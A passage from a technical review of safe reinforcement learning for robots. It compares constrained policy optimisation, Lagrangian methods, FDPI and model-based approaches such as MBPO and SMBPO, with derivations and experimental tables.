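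With the settings that Wagner and colleagues used for CPO, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. The usual limit of 25 contacts in 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5. Guaranteeing that the cost after an update is at most twice this limit would require $\epsilon$ below 0.0018, so the new policy's choice could not change the expected future cost by even 0.002 in any state. When each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once $\epsilon$ passes 0.07, which could easily happen when a robot is right next to a hazard.

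Smaller steps still reduce the excess that the bound permits, but halving it requires dividing $\delta$ by four. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would satisfy the limit exactly, given a safe starting policy, by adding the worst-case error to the surrogate cost. They didn't use it because its steps would be too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The bound assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly and has the true values of the quantities in it, but neither assumption holds for a neural network with thousands of parameters.

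CPO replaces the surrogate cost with a linear approximation around the current parameters, and the divergence with a quadratic one. It solves the resulting problem approximately to avoid inverting a huge matrix. A line search then shrinks the proposed step until the surrogate constraint holds. This catches errors from the linear approximation, but the line search uses the same batch of data that produced the step. If that batch happened to contain few collisions, both calculations will underestimate the cost.

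These errors can produce a policy over the limit, from which no permitted step may lead back to safety at once. CPO then ignores reward and makes an update that only reduces cost. (This recovery step changes the policy between batches. It does not take over the controls during an episode, as the backup policies in safety filters do.)

Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to each step's cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They made this prediction with a learned model, which they refitted at every iteration. This landmark method of learning from real data therefore also relied on a learned predictor to compensate for its approximations, and the margin did so almost completely in the experiments.

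*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) presents C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. The exact update would never violate the constraint if it started from a safe policy, but it is impossible to compute. C-TRPO therefore uses an approximation and, like CPO, still needs a recovery step.

### From the first CPO tests to Safety Gym

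In the original experiments, CPO looked clearly better than a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region. Achiam and colleagues used two tasks: Circle, where a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay within a narrower safe area, and Gather, where it collects apples and avoids bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there in every environment, with five or ten seeds for each.

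The Lagrangian method usually produced a safe final policy but exceeded the limit during training. With a four-legged "ant" in the Circle task, it roughly satisfied the constraint until about iteration 350. When the ant then learned to run, the multiplier needed to enforce the constraint rose faster than the algorithm could adjust it, and the constraint cost spiked. The ant's safe behaviour early in training could not be used to predict the penalty it would need once it became more capable. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could sharply reduce the return.

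The Safety Gym study of 2019 overturned this ranking. Ray and colleagues also ran CPO in the 18 environments where the two Lagrangian methods had cut the cost rate to about a quarter of PPO's. Stooke and colleagues summarise the comparison by saying that the simple Lagrangian methods "performed as well or better". Achiam was an author of both the CPO paper and the Safety Gym study, so a rival's careless implementation of CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

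One plausible reason is that a Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations. If the cost stays at 30 with a limit of 25, the multiplier keeps growing until the cost comes down. This accumulation removes persistent violations, but it also causes overshoot. CPO doesn't take past violations into account when it computes an update, so it can underestimate the cost in the same way each time.

The results in *Saute RL* suggest that neither CPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian is clearly better. On the Car robot's goal task, the mean cost of training episodes was 16.8 for CPO and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian, both only about 16% below the unconstrained learner's.

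### When the limit is zero

With a cost limit of zero, a plain Lagrangian multiplier can never decrease, because the cost can't fall below the limit. The multiplier ends up either too low to prevent violations or so high that the robot stops attempting the task, depending in some cases on its starting value. Under the same limit, CPO spends much of its time in the recovery step, where it ignores reward.

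Wagner and colleagues illustrate the effect on CPO with a two-state problem that can be pictured as a robot in a corridor. The corridor leads to a room that contains both the goal and a hazard, which the robot sometimes hits when it enters. The robot can reduce the cost by steering better or by entering less often. As long as its steering is imperfect, entering more often always increases the cost, so CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter. The robot may learn to steer perfectly and still hardly ever enter the room.

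Their alternative, SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the available improvement in safety. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy within the trust region, the next policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big)$$

and may use whatever freedom remains to increase reward. With $\beta = 1$ the rule reduces to CPO, and Wagner and colleagues use 0.75. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the exact version reaches the lowest possible cost and, for $\beta$ below 1, the highest return available at that cost. The practical version mixes one step that improves reward with another that reduces cost.

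They tested it on the hardest versions of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of zero for all the other methods, 20 million steps and five seeds. The Car robot's results show both the benefit and how much remains to be done:

| Method | Circle: return | Circle: mean cost | Circle: episodes without violation | Goal: return | Goal: mean cost | Goal: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
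| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.6 | 54 | 45% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.29 | 16 | 75% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 27 | 91% | −0.79 | 23 | 69% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −0.89 | 13 | 82% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.1 | 18 | 66% |

On the Circle task, SB-TRPO is about as safe as CPO and achieves nearly eight times the return. On the Goal task, CPO violates the constraint less often than SB-TRPO, but its return is negative, which means the robot tends to move away from the goal. SB-TRPO does reach goals, but a third of its episodes still contain a violation after 20 million steps.

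A looser limit does not solve the problem. When Wagner and colleagues raised CPO's limit to 15, the share of Circle episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 54%, and the return improved. For a swimming robot with a speed limit, the share fell from 99% to 0.1%. The robot used up the allowance for little gain, and its few safe episodes earned practically no return.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the best possible cost reduction, which could also make training more dangerous. Wagner and colleagues leave this question out of scope. Suppose the best possible update always removes the same fraction of the remaining cost. A method that achieves only three quarters of that reduction each time accumulates a third more cost ($1/0.75 \approx 1.33$) before it becomes safe. In practice, sampling noise could make the difference larger or smaller.

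None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect this is because all of them have noisy estimates from limited data and a cost signal that appears only when the robot touches something.

### The safety paradox

The second cause gets worse as the robot improves. A safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, so the agent estimates danger less accurately, which then makes the policy less safe. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox.

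A robot that is in contact with a hazard on 2.5% of its steps provides 500 examples of contact in a batch of 20,000 steps. If the rate drops to 0.05%, the batch contains 10. For independent events, the typical relative error of a count of $n$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it grows from 4% to 32%. At one contact in 100,000 steps, most batches contain no examples. Sparse rewards cause less trouble, because a robot that gets better at finding rewards also collects more examples of them.

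Yang and colleagues study an estimate of danger based on $N$, the number of steps until the first violation:

$$F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^N \mid s_0 = s\big]$$

An action's value is close to 1 just before a collision and close to 0 if a collision is far off. The paper uses $\gamma = 0.97$ and treats an action as safe if its value is at most 0.1, which corresponds to a collision at least 76 steps away.

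Their theorem bounds the average relative error of an estimate from $K$ independent rollouts in the environment:

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}}$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. They also prove, under some conditions, that a safer policy has a larger $\sigma_N$ in states far from a violation. With 100 rollouts, a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 10, the bound is about 0.2. If the policy becomes safer and both numbers grow fivefold, the bound is about 49.

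That increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because an upper bound on an error can grow more than the error itself. The second term doesn't shrink as $K$ increases, although the average of independent samples becomes more accurate with more of them. The theorem therefore makes the paradox plausible, but most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### A second policy that looks for trouble

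Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) adds a second policy that tries to violate the constraint. Whenever the running share of safe samples exceeds 95%, this dual policy collects half of the data. It has to stay close to the main policy, so if the main policy steers a robot around a hazard, the dual policy takes nearly the same route but goes through the hazard. The agent learns from both sets of data and reweights them to correct for the difference between the two policies' behaviour.

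Yang and colleagues compared FDPI with an otherwise identical method that lacks the dual policy, and with several established algorithms, on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used five seeds, 2 million steps and a cost limit of zero. Averaged over the tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost and nearly the highest return. On the easier version of the task in which the Point robot drives to a goal, the results over the last tenth of training were:

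| Method | Mean episode cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.55 | 3.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 14.7 |
| FDPI without the dual policy | 0.61 | 26.5 |
| FDPI | 0.09 | 25.8 |

The table also shows how much reusing data helps. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian discard each batch after an update, and they were trained here for 2 million steps, a tenth of what Wagner and colleagues trained them for. SAC-Lagrangian and both versions of FDPI build on SAC, which keeps learning from old data, and they reach much higher returns in the same number of steps.

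Two further results support the paradox. Without the dual policy, the cost still spiked late in training and the estimates of danger were less accurate. More violations in the data also led to a safer final policy, up to a point. On eight tasks, Yang and colleagues varied the share of safe samples that triggers the dual policy. Lowering this threshold from 98% to 90% reduced the main policy's cost from 0.7% of PPO's to 0.1%. At a threshold of 50%, the cost rose to 2% of PPO's, possibly because the data no longer resembled the main policy's behaviour.

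The claim of "lowest violation" almost certainly leaves out the dual policy's violations. The paper doesn't state this directly, but its other figures are hard to explain otherwise. In most environments, the share of unsafe samples in FDPI's stored data was about ten times as high as without the dual policy, while the reported cost was close to zero. The data store could hold 2 million samples and training lasted 2 million steps, so no samples were discarded. Near the end of a run, the share of unsafe samples is therefore close to the cost rate of the whole run.

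On most tasks, FDPI broke the constraint roughly ten times as often during training as the same method without the dual policy, but its final policy was safer. Yang and colleagues say they designed the method for training in a simulator, where violations do no damage. The dual policy is trained to violate the constraint, so on a physical robot it would cause collisions.

### What real data guarantee

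Collisions recorded in the real environment contain no model error, so the average cost of a fixed policy approaches its true value as the number of episodes grows. An estimate from a learned model may not, because more rollouts reduce sampling error but don't correct errors in the model.

Most model-free methods still rely on predictions from a critic, a network that estimates future reward or cost from the current state, and these predictions can be wrong. Wagner and colleagues ran SB-TRPO both with critics and with recorded returns alone. At the same $\beta$, the version without critics completed 66% of the Car robot's Goal episodes without a violation, compared with 40% for the version with critics, but its safe reward was lower (1.4 compared with 5.9). A slightly higher $\beta$ gave the version with critics a similar balance of safety and reward, so the critics did not make the method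 inherently less safe.

The guarantee is also weak for the small number of episodes that a robot can practically run. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7. A policy with a true mean cost of 32 would then appear to meet a limit of 25 in about one batch out of seven. Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. After 50 episodes in a row without a violation, the true violation rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, or 14 hours of driving at 60 steps per second, and the policy must not change during that time.

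Collecting 20,000 steps for each update also means that a single robot runs a newly dangerous policy for more than five minutes before the algorithm can change it.

The cost signal in most of these tasks records only harm. A robot that misses a hazard by a centimetre gets the same cost of zero as one that misses by a metre, so the agent has to hit something to learn where the danger is. A designer can add a warning cost for near misses, but that requires either knowing in advance what a near miss looks like or predicting it, as Achiam and colleagues did with their learned model. For agents that have to train in the real world, Yang and colleagues also point to methods that allow violations in a model but not in the environment.

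## Training on short rollouts from a learned model

Model-based agents train mostly in a learned model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the algorithm on which many of these agents build. It was designed to learn from fewer steps in the real environment. MBPO maximises reward without any constraint, and later researchers added penalties and cost limits to it.

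### The MBPO loop

MBPO repeats five steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven neural networks to all the real steps recorded so far. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state and the reward.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy, and record it.
3. Pick 400 recorded states at random. From each of them, run the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step, and store the results separately from the real data.
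4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the model-generated steps, using the model-free algorithm SAC.
5. Go back to step 2, or to step 1 after every 1,000 real steps.

Each network's distribution represents randomness in the environment. The networks differ because each trains on a different random resample of the data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so switching between them makes it harder for the policy to exploit one network's mistakes.

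Janner and colleagues call step 3 a *branched rollout*. Suppose a robot needs 300 steps to reach a cluttered corner of the room. A rollout from the start of the episode would need 300 consecutive predictions before the robot could practise there. A branched rollout starts in the corner, from a state the robot really visited, and simulates the current policy from there. Janner and colleagues kept $k$ at 1 on some tasks. They raised it from 1 to 15 during training on the one-legged Hopper, and to 25 on some other robots.

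### Fewer real steps

A model can reduce violations by shortening the time the agent spends learning in the real environment. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the return that SAC reached after 3 million. If both agents violated a constraint at the same constant rate, MBPO would have a tenth of the violations. MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement on Hopper and 40 minutes on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. MBPO's extra policy updates do not explain this speed, because SAC learned only slightly faster when Janner and colleagues gave it as many updates without a model.

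In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) directly measured the cost each method accumulated before it produced a policy that met the cost limit and earned a given return. Their algorithm, CMBPO, runs CPO mostly on branched rollouts. In AntSafe, the Ant runs forward and must keep its distance from walls it could knock over. In HalfCheetahSafe, a two-legged runner must stay clear of a moving obstacle ahead of it. AntCircle is the Circle task from the first CPO tests. Costs are in thousands.

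| Task and target return | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe, 2,500 | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetahSafe, 3,000 | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| AntCircle, 2,000 | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

The comparison with CPO is the most informative, since CMBPO uses the same policy update. Using the model reduced total cost by a factor of 29 on AntSafe and 22 on AntCircle, but only 1.7 on HalfCheetahSafe. Zanger and colleagues report that CMBPO needed 10 to 20 times fewer real steps than the model-free methods. If the saving on HalfCheetahSafe was close to that, CMBPO incurred several times as much cost per step there as CPO did. They also say that CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less steadily during training, and they suspect poor estimates early on. So the totals were lower because training was shorter, and behaviour during training was no safer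 and perhaps less safe.

The experiment used only four seeds for CMBPO and two for each competing method. CMBPO performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and strong correlations between the state variables.

### Danger foreseen

A learned model can also predict accidents before any have happened. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) observe that engineers often know which states count as accidents, such as a car being on the wrong side of the road. Model-free methods typically cannot use this knowledge and must have some accidents before learning to avoid them.

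Suppose a robot has often driven towards a pillar and turned away in time. A model can learn from those drives how the robot moves at each speed. In a rollout, the simulated robot can then drive straight into the pillar, and a rule supplied by the engineer ("overlapping with a pillar is a collision") marks the predicted state as unsafe. The policy learns to turn away earlier without the real robot hitting the pillar.

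CMBPO and the method of Thomas and colleagues both use a known function to identify unsafe events from the predicted state, so they don't have to learn the cost. If nobody can supply that function, the agent has to learn the cost from its own data, which must include real collisions, and the safety paradox that Yang and colleagues describe applies to its model too.

### From prediction errors to cost errors

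A policy that looks safe in the model may be unsafe in reality, because errors in single predictions can add up to a large error in expected cost. The *simulation lemma* bounds the error in expected cost in terms of the single-prediction errors. It is usually stated for reward, but the derivation for cost is the same.

Let $P$ be the real environment's transition probability and $\hat P$ the model's. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the true discounted cost of policy $\pi$, $J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi)$ its cost in the model, and $V_c(s)$ the true expected cost from state $s$ onwards. A given state and action have the same cost in the model as in the real environment.

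Now mix the two. Let $W_j$ be the expected cost when the model supplies the first $j$ next states and the real environment supplies all the rest. Then $W_0$ is the true cost, and as $j$ grows $W_j$ approaches the cost in the model. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in what supplies the next state after step $j$, so

$$W_j - W_{j+1} = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad \Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V_c(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\big[V_c(s')\big]$$

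where the expectation is over the state and action that the policy reaches after $j$ steps in the model. $\Delta$ is the amount by which the model underestimates future cost at a single step. Adding up these differences for all $j$ cancels everything except the first and last terms:

$$J_c(\pi) - J_c^{\text{model}}(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_j,a_j)\big] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho}\big[\Delta(s,a)\big]$$

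Here $\hat\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later steps weighted less. The true cost exceeds the predicted cost by exactly $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average one-step underestimate.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound of this form. They conclude that a policy can satisfy the cost limit in the model and violate it in the real environment, because ordinary optimisation in a model ignores $\Delta$. They address this by adding an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost.

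### How large can the gap be?

Take a step cost of 0 or 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that the discounted cost lies between 0 and 100. Suppose that the model's *total-variation error* is at most 0.01 at every step. This means that the model and the real environment never differ by more than one percentage point in the probability they give to any set of next states. The model can then misplace at most 1% of the probability, at worst moving it from next states with a future cost of 100 to next states with a future cost of 0. So $\Delta$ is at most $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and the gap is at most

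$$\frac{0.99}{1-0.99}\times 1 = 99$$

out of a possible 100. A model that is 99% right at every step therefore guarantees practically nothing about the cost of a policy.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this standard bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. With an error of $\epsilon$ per step, the exact worst case is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

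which is 49.7 for the numbers above. They give a two-state example that reaches this value, and it translates easily into costs. A robot has jammed itself against a wall, where it will stay forever at a cost of 1 per step, so its true cost is 100. The model gives it a 1% chance at each step of slipping free, after which it never touches anything again. The predicted cost is then 50.3, and the gap is 49.7. The standard bound assumes an error of 1 at every step of the rollout, but once the robot has slipped free in the model there is no further probability to misplace.

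Actual gaps are usually even smaller. The value of 100 for the misplaced probability assumes that the policy's future cost can jump from zero to the maximum in a single step. If the states that the model confuses differ in future cost by at most 10, the standard bound falls from 99 to 9.9. Errors may also have different signs in different states and partly cancel, and many have no effect on cost. For example, if a model places the robot slightly too far to the left on an open floor, $V_c$ is nearly the same at the predicted and actual positions.

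However, a bound of 9.9 is too loose to show that a policy meets the usual limit, which is about 2.5 in discounted terms. Total variation is also a poor measure of error for physics engines. If the real next state is certain and the model puts all its probability on a state a millimetre away, the total-variation error is 1, the maximum, even though the prediction is excellent for most purposes. Safety depends on $\Delta$, which tends to be largest at the edge of a hazard, where a small displacement determines whether there is contact.

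### Compounding error

The lemma weights errors by the states that the policy visits in the model, and a long rollout may visit states where the model has no data. Each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so once an error has moved the simulated robot somewhere slightly unrealistic, the next prediction is likely to be worse.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each prediction adds an error of 1 mm and that the robot's motion enlarges any existing error by 10% per step, as unstable motion such as hopping might. The error is about 16 mm after 10 steps and about 1,200 mm after 50. Without the 10% growth, it would be 50 mm after 50 steps.

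Janner and colleagues took the actions from a 450-step hopping sequence in the real Hopper environment and replayed them 1,000 times in the learned model. The predictions spread out over the rollout, and the regular hopping pattern faded. They also trained policies with different rollout lengths. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. At 200 steps the model was still accurate enough to use, but the policies were worse than with shorter rollouts. A fixed length of one step kept much of MBPO's advantage.

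The sum in the lemma partly explains this. If the model supplies only the first $k$ next states and the rest of the cost estimate is correct, only the first $k$ terms remain. The bound of 99 in the example then falls to 9.5 for 10 steps and to 0.99 for one. But the rest of the estimate comes from a critic, and a critic that learns only from model-generated steps will learn the policy's cost in the model, including all the model's errors. Short rollouts therefore leave model error in the final estimate, but they make each error smaller by keeping every prediction close to a state that the robot really visited.

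Janner and colleagues' case for short rollouts is partly empirical. Their first guarantee for branched rollouts was strongest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. For that guarantee, they assumed that the model gets worse at a fixed, pessimistic rate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They then measured the rate and found that it fell as the amount of training data grew. When an estimate of the rate replaces the assumption, the guarantee is strongest at a positive $k$, as long as the model is accurate enough. This may not hold on tasks where models generalise less well.

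### Why optimisation seeks out the errors

Even if a model's errors were random, with no tendency to underestimate cost, the model would probably underestimate the cost of the policy that the optimiser selects. The optimiser compares many policies and keeps those with a high predicted return and a predicted cost within the limit. A policy whose true cost exceeds the limit can pass that test only if the model underestimates its cost.

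Suppose the optimiser considers 100 policies with a true cost of 30 each, the limit is 25, and the model's cost predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. About 16 of the policies will appear to meet the limit, but all of them violate it. If the true costs were 10, the same errors would do no harm, because all the policies would be safe. But reward usually rises with risk, so an optimiser tends to choose policies with costs near the limit, where a small underestimate can cause a violation. Researchers call an optimiser's use of such errors *model exploitation*.

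The MBPO loop corrects such mistakes, but when the model has underestimated a danger, the correction comes from real violations. For example, if the model underestimates the danger of a narrow gap, the robot drives into the gap, hits something, and records the collision. The next model is more accurate there. If the model overestimates the danger, the robot stays away and may never collect the data that would show the mistake.

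Janner and colleagues looked for signs that the policy was exploiting the model's errors and did not find any. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. They attribute this to the short rollouts. The results support using MBPO to maximise reward, but they do not show whether a policy would exploit errors in predicted cost, because the tests had no cost limit. Underestimating cost is also more dangerous than underestimating reward, since it can make a policy that violates the limit appear safe.

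### A penalty that covers the point of no return

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), developed by Thomas and colleagues, extends MBPO with a penalty for accidents. It has no cost limit because the aim is to avoid accidents entirely. The engineer supplies the set of unsafe states, such as all states in which a walking robot has fallen over. The theory also assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

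An agent must avoid both unsafe states and *irrecoverable* ones, which are not violations themselves but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. The engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues assume only that an agent in an irrecoverable state will reach an unsafe one within some horizon of $H^*$ steps, whatever it does. For the car, it is enough to look ahead by the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

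SMBPO changes the reward so that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. How large does $C$ have to be? An action that leads to an irrecoverable or unsafe state can earn the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for at most $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts, so its value is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and in the worst case it earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ at each step, for a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better in every case if

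$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ must exceed about 0.11 for $H^* = 10$ and 1.73 for $H^* = 100$. When $H^* = 10$, a reckless robot can collect a discounted reward of at most 9.6 before it crashes, while a cautious one might collect nothing. A penalty of 0.11 per step after the crash is enough to cancel that difference. The required penalty grows exponentially with the horizon and is about 151 at $H^* = 500$.

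Ray and colleagues warned that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety. The threshold formula is consistent with that warning because it covers only the case of zero violations, where any penalty above the threshold is enough. It also applies to the policy that is optimal under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know.

### Worst cases in theory, averages in practice

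To extend the result to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. They call the model *calibrated* if the set always contains the true next state. The agent then values each action by the worst state in the set:

$$Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the predicted set and $\tilde r$ the reward with the penalty included. Because the true next state is in the set, this value can never be higher than the true one. If some action in a state has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, and $C$ is above the threshold, the action with the highest worst-case value is guaranteed to be safe.

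That condition limits the guarantee to states near the recorded data. Farther away, a calibrated set has to contain many states, some of them probably unsafe, in which case no action reaches the required value. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that the condition holds for states the agent has recorded.

The tested version of SMBPO uses an ensemble like MBPO's, and in each rollout a randomly chosen network supplies the next state. The critic therefore learns an average over the networks instead of the minimum. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and discouraged exploration.

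The averaging rule and the worst-case rule can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot can take a fast turn or a slow one, and five networks predict the result. Four predict that the fast turn succeeds, with a value of 50. The fifth predicts a fall, with a value of −11 (a penalty of 0.11 per step forever). All five give the slow turn a value of 30. The average for the fast turn is 37.8, so the averaging rule picks it, and the robot falls if the fifth network is right. The worst-case rule picks the slow turn because the lowest value for the fast turn is −11.

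Taking the minimum over the ensemble would not fully restore the guarantee either. In a continuous space, the true next state will almost never exactly match one of a few predicted points, so the ensemble is not calibrated in the strict sense. The theory explains why a penalty and a short lookahead can work, but only experiments can show that SMBPO itself is safer.

### SMBPO on four robots

Thomas and colleagues used four locomotion tasks from OpenAI Gym, an older collection of test environments that also run on MuJoCo. In Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, a violation is a fall. In Cheetah-no-flip, a violation occurs when a two-legged runner touches the ground with its head. Every violation ends the episode. They removed the bonus that three of these robots normally receive for each step they stay upright, so that the reward would not already include the safety goal. They also removed contact forces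 from the observations of Ant and Humanoid because these forces are hard to model.

SMBPO starts with data from a random policy, so nothing prevents violations at first. After each episode it refits the ensemble and recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far. It then generates 10-step rollouts and updates the policy on batches in which 10% of the steps are real. Rollouts of 5 steps performed slightly worse. The rollout length should ideally exceed $H^*$, but $H^*$ is unknown for these robots, and longer rollouts increase compounding error.

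The competitors included MBPO, which is SMBPO with $C = 0$, and a version of MBPO with the bonus for staying upright put back. The other four were model-free:

- Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when a critic predicts danger.
- SQRL rejects actions that its safety critic rates as too risky.
- RCPO subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from the reward.
- The fourth is a Lagrangian method with a constraint on risk.

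Thomas and colleagues ran five seeds per algorithm and plotted return against cumulative violations, which allows a comparison at equal return. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than the model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. MBPO learned about as fast as SMBPO, but with more violations. In a further test with fixed values of $C$, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. The results are presented only as curves, so they support a ranking of the methods better than precise ratios between them.

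The comparison with MBPO isolates the effect of the penalty, since everything else is the same. It shows that a learned model does not make training safe unless the agent also has an incentive to avoid accidents. MBPO without the bonus may even have given the robot an incentive to fall. The reward subtracts a small amount for large movements, so a robot that cannot yet run may receive less than zero, while MBPO counts a fallen robot's reward as exactly zero from then on.

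The comparison with the model-free methods is harder to interpret because SMBPO differs from them in more than its model. The engineer specifies which states are unsafe, and SMBPO applies this rule to every predicted state, while the critics of the other methods have to learn about danger from recorded violations. None of the four model-free methods uses SAC with SMBPO's fixed penalty, which would have shown how much the rollouts contribute. Zhang and Guo's results with a model-free method also suggest that part of the advantage may come from recognising danger early, with or without a model.

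The tasks also suit the method. Physics engines are deterministic, as the theory requires, and a robot that is tipping over usually hits the ground soon. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, where an action counts as irrecoverable if the probability of an accident exceeds a threshold, but do not test it. A heavy vehicle that needs several seconds to stop could be a problem even without randomness. At 20 steps per second, a three-second stop takes 60 steps, so a 10-step rollout that starts when the crash becomes unavoidable ends long before the crash. Only the critic could then pass the penalty back to the moment when braking would still have helped.

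### Does the speed carry over to other tasks?

The results for MBPO and SMBPO both come from OpenAI Gym tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar set of simulated robots on the same physics engine. With one-step rollouts and six seeds per task, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned all six.

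One cause of MBPO's failures was model error. In Gym, the one-step prediction error settled well below 25% of the size of the true value. On the six tasks where MBPO failed, it stayed above 25%, and on two hopping tasks above 100%, even for states from the agent's own data. But when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, MBPO still failed to learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks tested. So even a perfect model does not guarantee that an agent needs fewer real steps, and when it doesn't need fewer, the argument that fewer steps mean fewer violations does not apply.

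In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of MBPO's failure to two details of how it trains its networks. First, each network predicts the next state and the reward together. When the state values are on a much larger scale, the network can reduce its total error while learning little about the reward. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards clustered near zero. Second, the networks predict the next state indirectly, as a change from the current state, which made their predictions on this task much more uncertain. After Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected both problems, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed, and it kept its advantage in Gym. Variants of MBPO that filter or reject uncertain predictions had the same faults until they were corrected in the same way.

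Neither study measured violations, but the first fault would be worse in a safety problem. When a model predicts rewards near zero, the agent learns nothing useful. A model that learned cost in the same way could predict costs near zero, and the agent would then train with hardly any sign of danger and use the resulting policy in the real environment. SMBPO and CMBPO avoid this mistake because they apply a known rule to the predicted state, although the rule gives the wrong answer whenever the predicted state is wrong.

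## Correcting for model error with penalties, shorter rollouts and real data

More real data would correct a model that underestimates cost, but collecting it may involve the violations the model was supposed to prevent. Several methods therefore try to keep the agent safe while the model is still inaccurate. They estimate where the model may be wrong, then add a margin to the predicted cost, stop simulated rollouts sooner, or give more weight to real data.

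### Adding the possible error to the cost

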